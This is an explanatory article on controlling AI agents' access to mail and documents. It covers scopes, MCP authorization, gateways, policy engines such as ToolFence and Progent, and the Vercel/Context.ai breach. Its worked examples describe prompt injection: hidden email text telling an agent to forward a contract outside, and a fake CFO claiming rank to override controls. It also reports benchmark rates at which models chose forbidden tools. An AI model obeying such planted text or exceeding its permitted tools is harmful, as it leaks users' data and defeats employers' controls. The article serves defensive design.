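# Who should set an AI agent's access to documents and email: the agent platform, the data service, the identity provider or a third-party gateway

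## How an AI agent gets access to documents and email

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or sending a reply. Companies run agents in an agent platform, a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their documents and email are stored in a data service, such as Google Workspace or Microsoft 365. A connector links the two (OpenAI now calls its connectors "apps"). Once it is in place, someone has to decide what the agent may read, send and change.

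A company can limit an agent's access in four places. The data service can refuse a request for a document. The agent platform can withhold a tool from the agent. The identity provider, the system staff use to sign in to all their work applications (such as Okta or Microsoft Entra), can decline to issue a credential. A gateway, a separate product between the agent and the data service, can inspect each request. All four sets of controls are called "permissions", which causes confusion.

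### One request, there and back

An account manager whose company keeps its mail in Microsoft 365 might ask Claude to "summarise my client emails this week". Anthropic, which makes Claude, hosts the connector between Claude and Microsoft 365 and describes in some detail how it works.

Two approvals come first. On a company plan, an owner of the Claude account enables the connector, and then an Entra administrator consents to it on behalf of the whole organisation. After that the manager connects her own account by signing in at Entra, so her password never reaches Anthropic. Entra issues an access token, the credential that the connector will present to show what access it has. From then on a request runs roughly like this:

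1. The platform gives the model the manager's sentence along with the tools that the connector offers. The model picks the email search tool and fills in its filters for sender and date.
2. The platform sends that call, with the access token attached, to the connector's server.
3. The first token works only at the connector's server. The server therefore goes back to Entra and exchanges it for a second token, one that Microsoft Graph (the programming interface to Microsoft 365 data) will accept. Engineers call this an on-behalf-of exchange, because the second token still stands for the manager.
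4. Microsoft's service checks that the second token carries the right scope, meaning a named permission such as Mail.Read, and that the manager herself has a right to the mailbox.
5. The matching messages travel back through the connector's server to the platform, which puts their text in front of the model, and the model writes the summary.

Anthropic's backend encrypts and stores the tokens. An access token usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes. The backend uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without another sign-in, and by default the refresh token expires after 90 days without use. Only the connector's server can use the Graph token, which never reaches the manager or the Claude app on her machine. The mail stays in Microsoft 365, except that if the platform saves the chat, it also keeps the search results. Companies that use Claude's desktop app can also register their own application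 in Entra. Anthropic's service then receives the user's token with each request and makes the same exchange.

The scopes in that second token are much broader than the request. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) describes two applications in the company's Entra directory, one for sign-in and one that holds the Graph permissions, and says the list of permissions looks alarming at first glance. The list covers mail, calendars, Teams chats, meeting recordings and SharePoint sites, and for companies that let the agent write, it includes Mail.Send and Files.ReadWrite.All. According to Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access*, Entra records each grant, and every token the application later requests for that user contains all the granted scopes. So if the administrator has consented to the full list, the token that Claude's connector fetches to summarise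 a week of mail also permits sending mail, and only a setting in Claude stops the agent from doing so.

No scope corresponds to "client emails this week" either. Google's scopes for Gmail are typical: one lets an application view all messages and settings, another shows headers and labels but not message bodies, a third permits sending, and a fourth permits reading, composing and sending. None limits access by correspondent or date. In the manager's request, the restriction to clients and to this week exists only in the search filters that the model wrote in step 1. If the model had left out the date, the mail service would have returned older messages without any error.

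### What MCP adds

Claude's connector follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard agents use to call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the MCP developer kits a month, four times the figure at the start of the year. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the standard that covers access, builds on OAuth, the usual way on the web to let one application act inside another without sharing a password.

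Authorization in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates three roles. The MCP client, which belongs to the agent platform, obtains tokens and presents them. An authorization server issues the tokens, and the MCP server, on the connector's side, checks them. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces the exchange for an assistant contacting a company's file store for the first time. The assistant sends a request without a token, and the server rejects it. The rejection identifies the right authorization server and may name the scope the request needs, such as "files:read". The user signs in to the authorization server and consents, and the assistant tries again with a token. If it later tries to write a file, the MCP server can refuse again and name the missing scope, and the client can then request broader access.

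The standard also requires an MCP server to reject any token that the authorization server did not issue specifically for that MCP server, and forbids it from forwarding the client's token to another service. This is why the exchange in step 3 is needed.

Authorization is optional in the MCP standard. Where a server does support it, the standard does not specify which tools or arguments a given scope should cover. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, leaves that decision to the agent's runtime or the tool's server. Dissanayaka worries that because OAuth captures the user's consent only once, when she connects, the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways she never imagined.

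### Delegated access and application-wide access

The manager's connector uses delegated access, in which an application acts for one signed-in person. Two checks have to succeed, one on the application and one on the person. In Microsoft's example, a user called Alice tries to open a file through an application. The request succeeds only if the application has the Files.Read scope for Alice and the file is in her own drive.

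With application-wide access, the application signs in as itself, without a user, which suits backups and overnight jobs. Microsoft's Files.Read.All can be granted as either a delegated or an application permission. The delegated version lets an application read any file the signed-in user can open, while the application version lets it read any file in the company. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* calls such access "fully unconstrained" within whatever the permission governs. Application-wide access generally needs an administrator's consent, whereas users can often consent to delegated access to their own data unless their employer has turned that off.

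Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector supports only delegated access. In Claude Tag, a beta product that lets colleagues call on Claude in shared chat channels, the Google connector instead uses a credential that belongs to Claude. Anthropic recommends creating a dedicated Google account for Claude, which starts with no access until someone shares folders with it. Anthropic also warns that anyone in a channel where the connector is on can ask Claude to read anything that account has access to.

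That warning also applies to application-wide access in general. With delegated access, the data service checks each user's own rights, so it already distinguishes a junior analyst from the finance director. With a shared or company-wide credential, every request reaches the service under the same identity, so some other layer has to distinguish the two users if they are to get different answers.

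### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Delegated access is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model takes text in a document, email or web page as an instruction. For example, one of the week's emails could come from a stranger posing as a client and contain an instruction in white text to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The model reads that line in the same stream of text as the manager's request, and may follow it.

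David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent it because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text, not an access token) from everything before it, whoever wrote it. David C thinks there is a good chance the problem will never be fully fixed.

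The article's preferred term for the model is "confused deputy", meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone else leads into misusing it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff there gave a compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics on its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing data was lost.

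Hardy thought the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's rights, and could not indicate which it was using for which file. He favoured replacing file names with what he called capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so a user could only pass the compiler a file that the user had the authority to write.

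The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance describes a connector server that uses one fixed identity with an outside service on behalf of many clients. Once a user approves that identity, the service keeps a record of the approval, and an attacker's client can use that approval without the user seeing a consent screen. The guidance says such servers should ask for consent separately for each client, which ordinary code can do.

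Repairs of this kind do not help the account manager. When the model obeys the stranger's email, every check succeeds: the token is genuine, the scope covers sending, and the mailbox is hers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call. Instructions in the prompt do not reliably prevent this. Silverlock writes, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Both would put the limit outside the model, and David C asks for deterministic safeguards, which are checks run by ordinary code that give the same answer for the same request in the same state.

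### Deciding, recording and enforcing

"Permissions" can refer to deciding what access to allow, recording that decision, or enforcing it. In the manager's case, an administrator decided that Claude's connector may read staff mail. Entra recorded the decision as the Mail.Read scope and writes it into each token. The mail service enforces the decision by checking the token and refusing the request if the scope is missing. Deciding and recording together make up provisioning, and the place in the software where the refusal happens is the enforcement point.

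Different parties can do each job, as the table shows.

| Party | Deciding | Recording | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Consents for her own data, if the employer allows it; answers approval prompts (requests to confirm an action before it goes ahead) | None | None |
| Employer's administrator | Chooses the connectors, the scopes and the staff who get them | Enters those choices in the other parties' settings | None |
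| Data service | Defines which scopes exist and which need an administrator | Keeps sharing settings and mailbox rights | Checks the scope and the user's rights on each request |
| Agent platform | Sets the defaults for each tool | Keeps its own roles (named sets of permissions for groups of staff) and tool settings | Withholds tools; holds an action until the user confirms |
| Identity provider | Little of its own; follows the employer | Keeps staff groups and, in Entra's case, consent to applications | Refuses to issue a token |
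| Gateway | Little of its own; follows the employer | Keeps its rules and may hold the credentials | Blocks or passes each request that goes through it |

Users and administrators can make many of the decisions about an agent's access, but they depend on settings in someone else's software to enforce them. Employers have the final say over their staff. According to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, a company's administrators can require their own consent even for scopes that Microsoft would let users approve. Google likewise lets administrators restrict particular high-risk scopes, such as sending mail or deleting files.

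Changing one of these records does not update the others. OpenAI describes the provider's approval, the OAuth scopes and ChatGPT's action settings as separate checks. Approving a scope at Google therefore does not turn on the matching action in ChatGPT, and changing ChatGPT's policy on future actions does not revoke the consent recorded at Google. An administrator who changes only one record may leave an old grant active in another.

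One company can also occupy several rows of the table. Microsoft runs Entra, stores the mail and sells Copilot. This is partly why "third-party vendor" is ambiguous in discussions of who should manage access. In its administrator settings, Google uses "third-party" for applications that neither Google nor the customer made, so the agent platform is the third party. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* applies the phrase to the identity provider and the connected services, and leaves access decisions to them. A gateway seller will probably mean the gateway. A proposal to "let the third-party vendor handle permissions" could therefore refer to any of four parties, and no one can assess it until the vendor is named.

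### Effective access

When several layers can each refuse a request, the agent can do only what all of them allow. Microsoft defines the effective permission of a delegated application as the intersection of what the user may do and what the application may do. The same definition extends to any number of layers. For the account manager it might look like this:

```
U = {read own mail, send own mail, read sales mailbox}   (her rights at the mail service)
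S = {read own mail, send own mail}                       (scopes in the token)
P = {read own mail, read sales mailbox}                  (tools enabled in the agent platform)
```

Her agent's effective access is U ∩ S ∩ P = {read own mail}. The agent cannot send mail because nobody enabled the tool for it, even though the token would permit it. It cannot access the shared sales mailbox because the token lacks the scope. Each layer can only narrow the access that the others allow. For example, OpenAI says that a Google action an administrator has turned on in ChatGPT still produces an error if the company has not approved the corresponding scope at Google.

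Application-wide access is dangerous because U then covers the whole company's data, and only S and P limit what the agent can reach. With a shared account like the one in Claude Tag, U is whatever that account can access, regardless of who is asking.

None of the three sets contains anything like "client emails from this week". Silverlock proposes adding a fourth set that would, defined in advance by a template for each kind of task. For instance, a template could let a reconciliation job read three named tables and post to one channel. Before the work began, the system would restrict the agent to what the template, the user's rights and the agent's rights all permit. That would bring the limit close to what the manager asked for, but someone would have to write a template for every kind of task. Silverlock presents the design as a reference architecture for others to build.

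Each operation needs its own intersection of permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a valid permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an agent that may read a document does not thereby have authority to pass it to an outside service. The intersection also covers only the layers that a request passes through. OpenAI cautions that controls on an app's live actions do not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from data it has already synced from the same service. The agent can access anything that at least one route allows, so a company that blocks only the live search leaves the synced copy available.

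## Instructions in the prompt compared with rules enforced outside the model

The layers described so far are all software that can block a request. An easier way to limit an agent is to write an instruction into its prompt, such as "you are an analytics agent, use only the analytics tools". The prompt itself can't block a request, so the limit holds only when the model follows the instruction.

### How often models obey

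Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how often this happens. The test uses 507 tools in MCP format, covering services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each labeled with a domain such as payments or analytics. In each of the 200 tasks Uppala wrote, an agent restricted to one domain gets a request whose best-fitting tool belongs to another. The request names the forbidden operation outright in 50 tasks and only implies it in another 50. In 50 more, the requester claims to have the rank to override the rules. For example, a self-described CFO tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund. The remaining 50 tasks start with a harmless request that leads up to a forbidden one.

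The test used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In the unfiltered condition, the model received a list of 71 to 182 tools, both permitted and forbidden, with no guidance. In the prompted condition, it received the same list, plus a system prompt that named the permitted tools and forbade all others. In the governed condition, a proxy (a simple kind of gateway) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model picked a forbidden tool.

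| Model | Unfiltered | Prompted | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The same prompt stopped nearly all of Llama's violations but fewer than a quarter of Qwen's. When the request only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen picked a forbidden tool slightly more often with the prompt (58%) than without it (52%), a difference of three tasks. Claims of rank worked best on Haiku. It picked a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without the prompt, including the CFO's refund, and still did so in 22% with it. An administrator could not have predicted these figures from the models' general ability and would have to test each new model separately.

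None of the tasks got past the proxy, because the model had to choose from a list that contained no forbidden tools. The proxy also checks each call as it arrives, in case a model invents a tool's name or copies one from a malicious email. Because the code enforces the limit, any model would score zero, even over a million tasks, as long as the tools carry the right labels and the agent's role is genuine. In Uppala's single-machine setup, the proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list.

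The figures for the prompt are less solid, and I suspect they are too high for current products. Uppala required the model to call a tool on every task, so it could not decline. In a follow-up that removed this requirement, the models received 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. Restrained only by the prompt, Haiku called no tool for 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These requests differed from the 200 adversarial ones, but the result suggests that forcing a tool call accounts for some of Haiku's 11.5%. Newer models also resist attacks better. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which tests another gateway of this kind, ran two current models on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Without a defence, neither model followed any of the malicious instructions, though the test had only 20 cases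 per condition. With a built-in defence that marks untrusted text, two of the 20 attacks succeeded against one model. Uppala also tried only one prompt, and a better one might restrain the models more effectively.

None of this makes a prompt a security boundary, because even a low failure rate lets some attacks through and an attacker can keep trying. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* shows what happens when attackers fool an agent.

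The 2026 paper runs the agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, inside a compartment with channels only to the functions its task needs. In 249 AgentDojo attack cases, the fooled model attempted 2,095 calls to functions outside its compartment, and the kernel blocked them all.

Uppala's proxy offers no protection if someone forges an agent's role, tampers with the tool registry, or has the agent hand its work to another agent with wider permissions. The score depends only on which tool the model picks, so an agent with permission to send mail could send any file to any address and still get zero, the best possible score.

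### What a rule outside the model computes

Closing that gap takes a check that looks at more than the tool's name. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a runtime for agents, write the check as a function:

```
D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny
```

For the account manager's agent, the tool might be `send_email` and the arguments the recipient and the text. The state covers what has happened so far and the mode the agent is in, such as read-only. The policy is a list of rules, each with a condition on the tool, the arguments and the state, and an outcome. "Ask" produces an approval prompt. Her employer might write:

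```
search_email   any arguments                      → allow
send_email     all recipients on the client list  → ask
send_email     any other recipient                → deny
```

If the stranger's hidden text causes the model to try to forward a contract to an outside address, the third rule blocks the message, because ordinary code evaluates the proposed call and injected text cannot change how that code works.

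Agentao applies its absolute prohibitions first, then the read-only mode, then any denials specific to the current run, and finally the company's general rules. The first match among the general rules decides, but a broad "allow" there cannot override a prohibition because prohibitions are checked earlier. If no rule matches, Agentao asks for confirmation when the tool's own settings require it, and otherwise allows the call. Progent, a system described below, blocks any call that no rule allows. When a connector gains a new tool, the tool may therefore work under Agentao's default before anyone has considered it, whereas under Progent's it stays off until someone writes a rule allowing it.

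A system can easily lose track of what has been used when several agents share a limit. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent authorized to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two others and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company ends up with two items. A retry after a time-out can cause the same problem, because the original order may have gone through. The check needs a single shared record and must reserve the item there before the purchase goes ahead.

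### Why a list of permitted tools is too coarse

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named on a bill, and text planted elsewhere proposes the same payment to a different account. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compare the two calls:

```
send_money(BillPay, 100)   the payment the user asked for
send_money(Mallory, 100)   the payment the attacker wants
```

A list of permitted tools allows both, because the tool and the amount are the same and the list does not cover recipients. This gap is common. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited a set of agent frameworks and found that by default they controlled which tools an agent had but did not authorise each call.

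ToolFence closes the gap by restricting the arguments before the agent starts. A separate model reads only the user's request and the trusted tool definitions, then writes a set of permissions for the task. Each permission covers one tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and sets a condition on each argument. A sensitive value must exactly match the request or a trusted record, or come from a named field in the output of a named tool. The agent may choose harmless values freely.

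Ordinary code then compares every call with these permissions. The payment to Mallory fails because the only payment permission is for BillPay, and a second payment to BillPay fails because that permission covers one use. If a legitimate task needs an unforeseen step, such as searching a drive for the file to attach, an isolated model reviews the proposed step and may add a permission for it.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four benchmarks. With Qwen3-max as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded changed as follows.

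| Benchmark | Kind of attack | No defence | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions planted in data | 21.2% | 0% |
| ASB | Planted instructions and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% |

The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points, and on a sample of AgentDojo cases it took 1.63 times as long. Checking arguments provides much of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed that check in a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, and the agent completed almost no extra tasks.

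A further experiment tested 285 unauthorised proposals, adding the checks one at a time. A permission that restricted only which tool could be used let through about 89% of them. After checks on the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses were added, five remained. The stage and number-of-uses checks account for most of that drop, but its size partly reflects how many wrong-stage and repeated calls Li and colleagues had added to the test set. The remaining five all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence accepted the account because the user had named it, and no check on the source of a value can protect a user who has already been deceived.

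### Letting a model write the rules

Nobody can write new rules by hand for every request, so ToolFence has a model write them. This brings back some of the original problem, because the rules are only as good as the model that wrote them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by limiting what the rule-writing model can change on its own.

In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the policy must expand to allow reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can then narrow to allow messages only to that name. However, one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the rule-writing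 model follows that instruction, it will propose adding `send_email` to the policy.

Progent compares every proposed policy with the current one. Write A(P) for the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

that is, if it allows nothing that the old policy did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, checks this for every tool and every possible argument. Progent applies narrowings automatically, and anything else needs approval. Between approvals the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if an attacker controls what the rule-writing model proposes.

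With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. Shi and colleagues got these results with a setting that approved every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The guarantee about narrowing therefore had no effect, and the low rates show only that GPT-4o wrote good policies. With only its initial policy, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate was 0%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check, although tasks in a real office may be less predictable.

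Neither system stops an attack that needs no extra permission. The account manager's agent has to read her mail to summarise it, so a malicious email can still lead it to write a false summary. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope both attacks on the agent's text output and attacks that steer the agent toward one valid option over another, such as a particular seller's product.

### Narrowing a role to one task

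Companies usually give permissions to roles, and a role's permissions have to cover everything that anyone in it might need, which is far more than a single task needs. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes treating the role's permissions as an upper limit. A classifier selects the permissions within that limit that the current task needs, and separate rules forbid dangerous combinations.

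*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the narrower set of permissions instead of asking a model for it. It reads a service's OAuth scopes and records which tools each one covers, treating a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in it. The agent starts with no permissions, and the user approves new ones as they are needed, much as on a phone. MiniScope also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it. The check matters because the underlying token may permit much more than the task requires, as with the Microsoft 365 connector. An agent that was only summarising mail could not send any, even if the token allowed it.

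Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive. When asked to choose the smallest set of permissions, commercial language models got it right only 70% to 83% of the time, and open-source models 20% to 34%. MiniScope's check added at most 7% to the running time. Over three simulated months of Gmail use, the rate at which users had to confirm something ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user, so some would be interrupted often.

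MiniScope protects only at the level of scopes, so if a task needs permission to send mail, MiniScope does not check who receives it. Scopes are often broad. *OAuthHub* (2026) found that Slack's add-on for Google Drive can see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Drive files, although its functions only need to create files and change how they are shared.

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google ones, two or more sets of permissions were each sufficient, every permission in each set was needed, and no set contained another. One such task is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One suitable scope covers 286 operations in 10 services and includes writing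 to BigQuery. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Which is safer depends on whether the company worries more about altered data or leaked data, and a solver cannot decide that. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages do not measure how often working agents meet this problem.

MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. Zhou and Zhang point out that the plan itself may be the problem. In their example, an agent preparing a report could either process a set of approved records locally or pull a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission requested for the second plan may be necessary, and a perfect optimiser would then grant them all, even though the first plan does the job with less. They propose that the agent first look for a good enough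 plan that needs only the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none.

### How a correct rule can still fail

Zhou and Zhang use an example to show how a restriction is lost when a system turns a policy into something a mail service can check. Suppose the account manager correctly allows the agent to send this summary to Alice. The system then requests a token that grants permission to send mail but doesn't specify the recipient or the content. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service correctly finds that the token is genuine and has the right scope, so it delivers the message.

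*Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces the problem to the design of scopes, which cover a type of operation, such as sending, but not its arguments. The service therefore treats every message sent with the token as equally authorised.

Zhou and Zhang express what should have held as an inclusion condition:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is everything that implements it, including tokens, settings and checks. E(M(P)) is the set of effects that those controls allow. These are technical events, such as a request to a mail server, so α translates them into the policy's terms, such as "the summary went to Bob". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The condition means that the controls must allow only what the policy permits.

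In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains one effect, the summary reaching Alice. The token allows any message to any address, so the condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. The condition does not require controls to allow every permitted action. Controls that block some permitted actions hinder the company's work but do not violate the policy.

Gmail's scopes cannot restrict who receives a message, so a company using Gmail has to check the recipient before the request reaches Google, on every route the agent could use to send mail. Software can verify the condition automatically if three requirements are met. First, a program must be able to fully analyse both the policy and the description of each tool's effects. Second, the translation α must include every resource that a call could touch, even if it also includes some that the call could not. Third, the agent must have no way around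 the checks. The second requirement can fail without anyone noticing. A tool's maker may change the tool so that it also passes data to an outside service, without changing its name or arguments, and the old description will then miss the new disclosure.

### The case for letting a model judge

All of this assumes that someone can write down in advance what an agent should be able to do. In *Beyond Zero*, which sets out Google's plans for its own security, Valente and Zalewski (2026) doubt that: "Static policies are insufficient to codify the dynamic nature of today's enterprises." People change projects, documents become sensitive, and agents make far more requests than any security team can review, so permissions broad enough to keep everyone working will also allow abuse.

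The design keeps a "floor" of fixed rules and adds an AI reasoning engine on top. The engine uses the user's job and current assignments, the sensitivity of the data, and what the user and agent have been doing. It can allow a request, deny it, or issue a challenge, such as requiring a reason, a touch of a security key or a manager's approval.

In Beyond Zero's main example, an agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports, tries to open a confidential strategy document. The older, application-level check allows this because both the agent and the employee using it are authorised. Beyond Zero takes into account that the employee works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast, and that normally only the strategy and finance teams open this document. It requires the employee to confirm the request and then get approval from the team that owns the data. After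 the employee fails these challenges and a slower analysis of other recent activity, the system cuts off the employee's access.

The example supports fixed rules more than it first appears to. A written policy stops SalesGenie by requiring a matching work assignment for highly confidential data. AI helps beforehand, by classifying the document and tracking who works on what, and afterwards, by looking for suspicious patterns. Much of that work has to happen in advance because a model would take too long to reason about each request as it arrived. Valente and Zalewski give no measurements. Google's *Going Beyond Zero*, which announced the paper, promises data on the implementation in later papers.

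*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also mixes the two approaches, combining fixed rules with checks by a language model and manual review. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity, the arguments, the target address and the session history, so a fixed rule can include a good deal of context.

Valente and Zalewski are right that fixed rules block some legitimate work. In the *aiAuthZ* test, a strict list of permitted payees cut completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The models had already resisted every attack without help, so on that test the list reduced task completion without adding protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of such systems should measure wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

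Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using Llama 3.3 70B as the agent on ASB.

| Who decides | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% | 1.0× |
| A model judges every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 3.6× |
| Fixed rules for the task, with no additions | 35.8% | 4.8% | 1.5× |
| Rules, with a model reviewing missing permissions | 44.3% | 5.1% | 1.8× |

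Fixed rules alone let the fewest attacks through, but the agent completed less of its work than it did with no defence. Combining fixed rules with a model's judgement let the agent complete the most tasks and was nearly as safe as fixed rules alone. Having a model judge every call also worked fairly well, but it took twice as long to run as the combined system.

These attacks were not aimed at the judge, however. AgentLAB uses an automated attacker that refines each attack in advance and spreads it over several records that the agent will read. ToolFence still let 29.4% of these attacks through with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama. Li and colleagues give two reasons. Some malicious actions fitted the rules because the attacker had planted false options that looked like legitimate next steps. In other cases, the reviewing model approved overly broad permissions because the attack had made them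 look necessary. A model that can grant permissions is itself a target for prompt injection, even when it is isolated from the agent.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between using context to choose within an agent's existing permissions and widening those permissions. If the agent already has permission to write to Alice, it can look up her address in a company directory. A request in a document to copy in Bob does not give the agent permission to write to him. A model is often the best tool for interpreting context, but only someone with the authority to widen the agent's permissions can do so.

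If a model narrows access too far, the task goes unfinished and the user will probably notice, but if it widens access too far, it may expose the company's data without anyone noticing. That is a good reason to let models narrow permissions freely and to send expansions to a person or a fixed rule, as Progent can. A company can also set permanent rules, which Progent checks before any rule written for a task. If the account manager's employer forbids sending contracts outside the company, that ban holds even when the model writing the task's rules has read the stranger's email.

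## Consent and limits at the service that stores the data

The account manager could connect Claude to her mail because an administrator had approved the connector first. Some companies leave that decision to each employee. The data service shows the employee a consent screen listing the scopes that the application wants, and once she clicks "Allow", nobody else at the company has to agree. (Some companies now replace these screens with single sign-on through the identity provider.)

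The application's developer decides which scopes are on the list. According to Xu, Google publishes a table of the scopes that permit each operation in 517 of its programming interfaces. Any one of an operation's scopes is enough, so the developer can choose among them. A broad scope is convenient because the developer will not have to ask again when the product gains a feature. For *OAuthHub*, researchers installed 62 applications from Google's Workspace Marketplace and compared the access each one requested with the functions in its description. Fifty (81%) requested more than those functions needed, though the researchers had no source code and may have missed needs that the descriptions left out.

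### One employee's grant: Vercel and Context.ai

In April, Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, disclosed a breach that began with one of these grants. The following sequence of events comes from its bulletin and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

1. In June 2025, Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite" for consumers, in which agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications.
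2. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer.
3. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the consumer product down. By then the intruder had probably copied access tokens belonging to some of the product's users, but Context.ai learned this only in April, partly from Vercel.
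4. The intruder appears to have used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel, the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to enter the employee's account at Vercel.
5. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, the settings that a program loads when it runs. These often include database passwords and keys to other services. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive, and the attacker decrypted ones that they had not marked.

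Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that nobody had compromised the software packages it publishes. It closed the incident on October 16.

Context.ai writes that the intruder "likely" took the tokens and "appears" to have used one at Vercel. Neither company lists the scopes behind "Allow All" or explains how a token led to control of a whole Google account. Trend Micro traces the break-in at Context.ai to a Lumma Stealer malware infection in about February 2026, which neither company's statement mentions. Vercel has confirmed that the intruder read environment variables but has not confirmed a larger theft, so any seller's claim to have more data remains unconfirmed.

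The intrusion did not require fooling a language model. Rules inside Context.ai's product could not have stopped the intruder, who used the token without the product. Shutting down Context.ai's servers did not help either, because that does not cancel a copied token. Only limits at Google could still apply, either by preventing the grant or by revoking it. Context.ai points out that Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee make such a broad grant.

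### Predicting or automating the user's choice

If employees grant too much access, software might be able to choose permissions for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well a program could predict users' decisions. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about tasks such as booking a flight, deciding whether the assistant could share particular items of data with a tool. The possible answers were "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" and "never share". In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need.

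Participants shared too much far more often than too little. 97% of them shared at least one unnecessary item, and nobody judged every item correctly. When participants believed that an unnecessary item was needed, they shared it 78% of the time. In work tasks, they chose "always share" less often for requests involving a cloud drive (23%) than for those involving email (28%) or calendars (44%).

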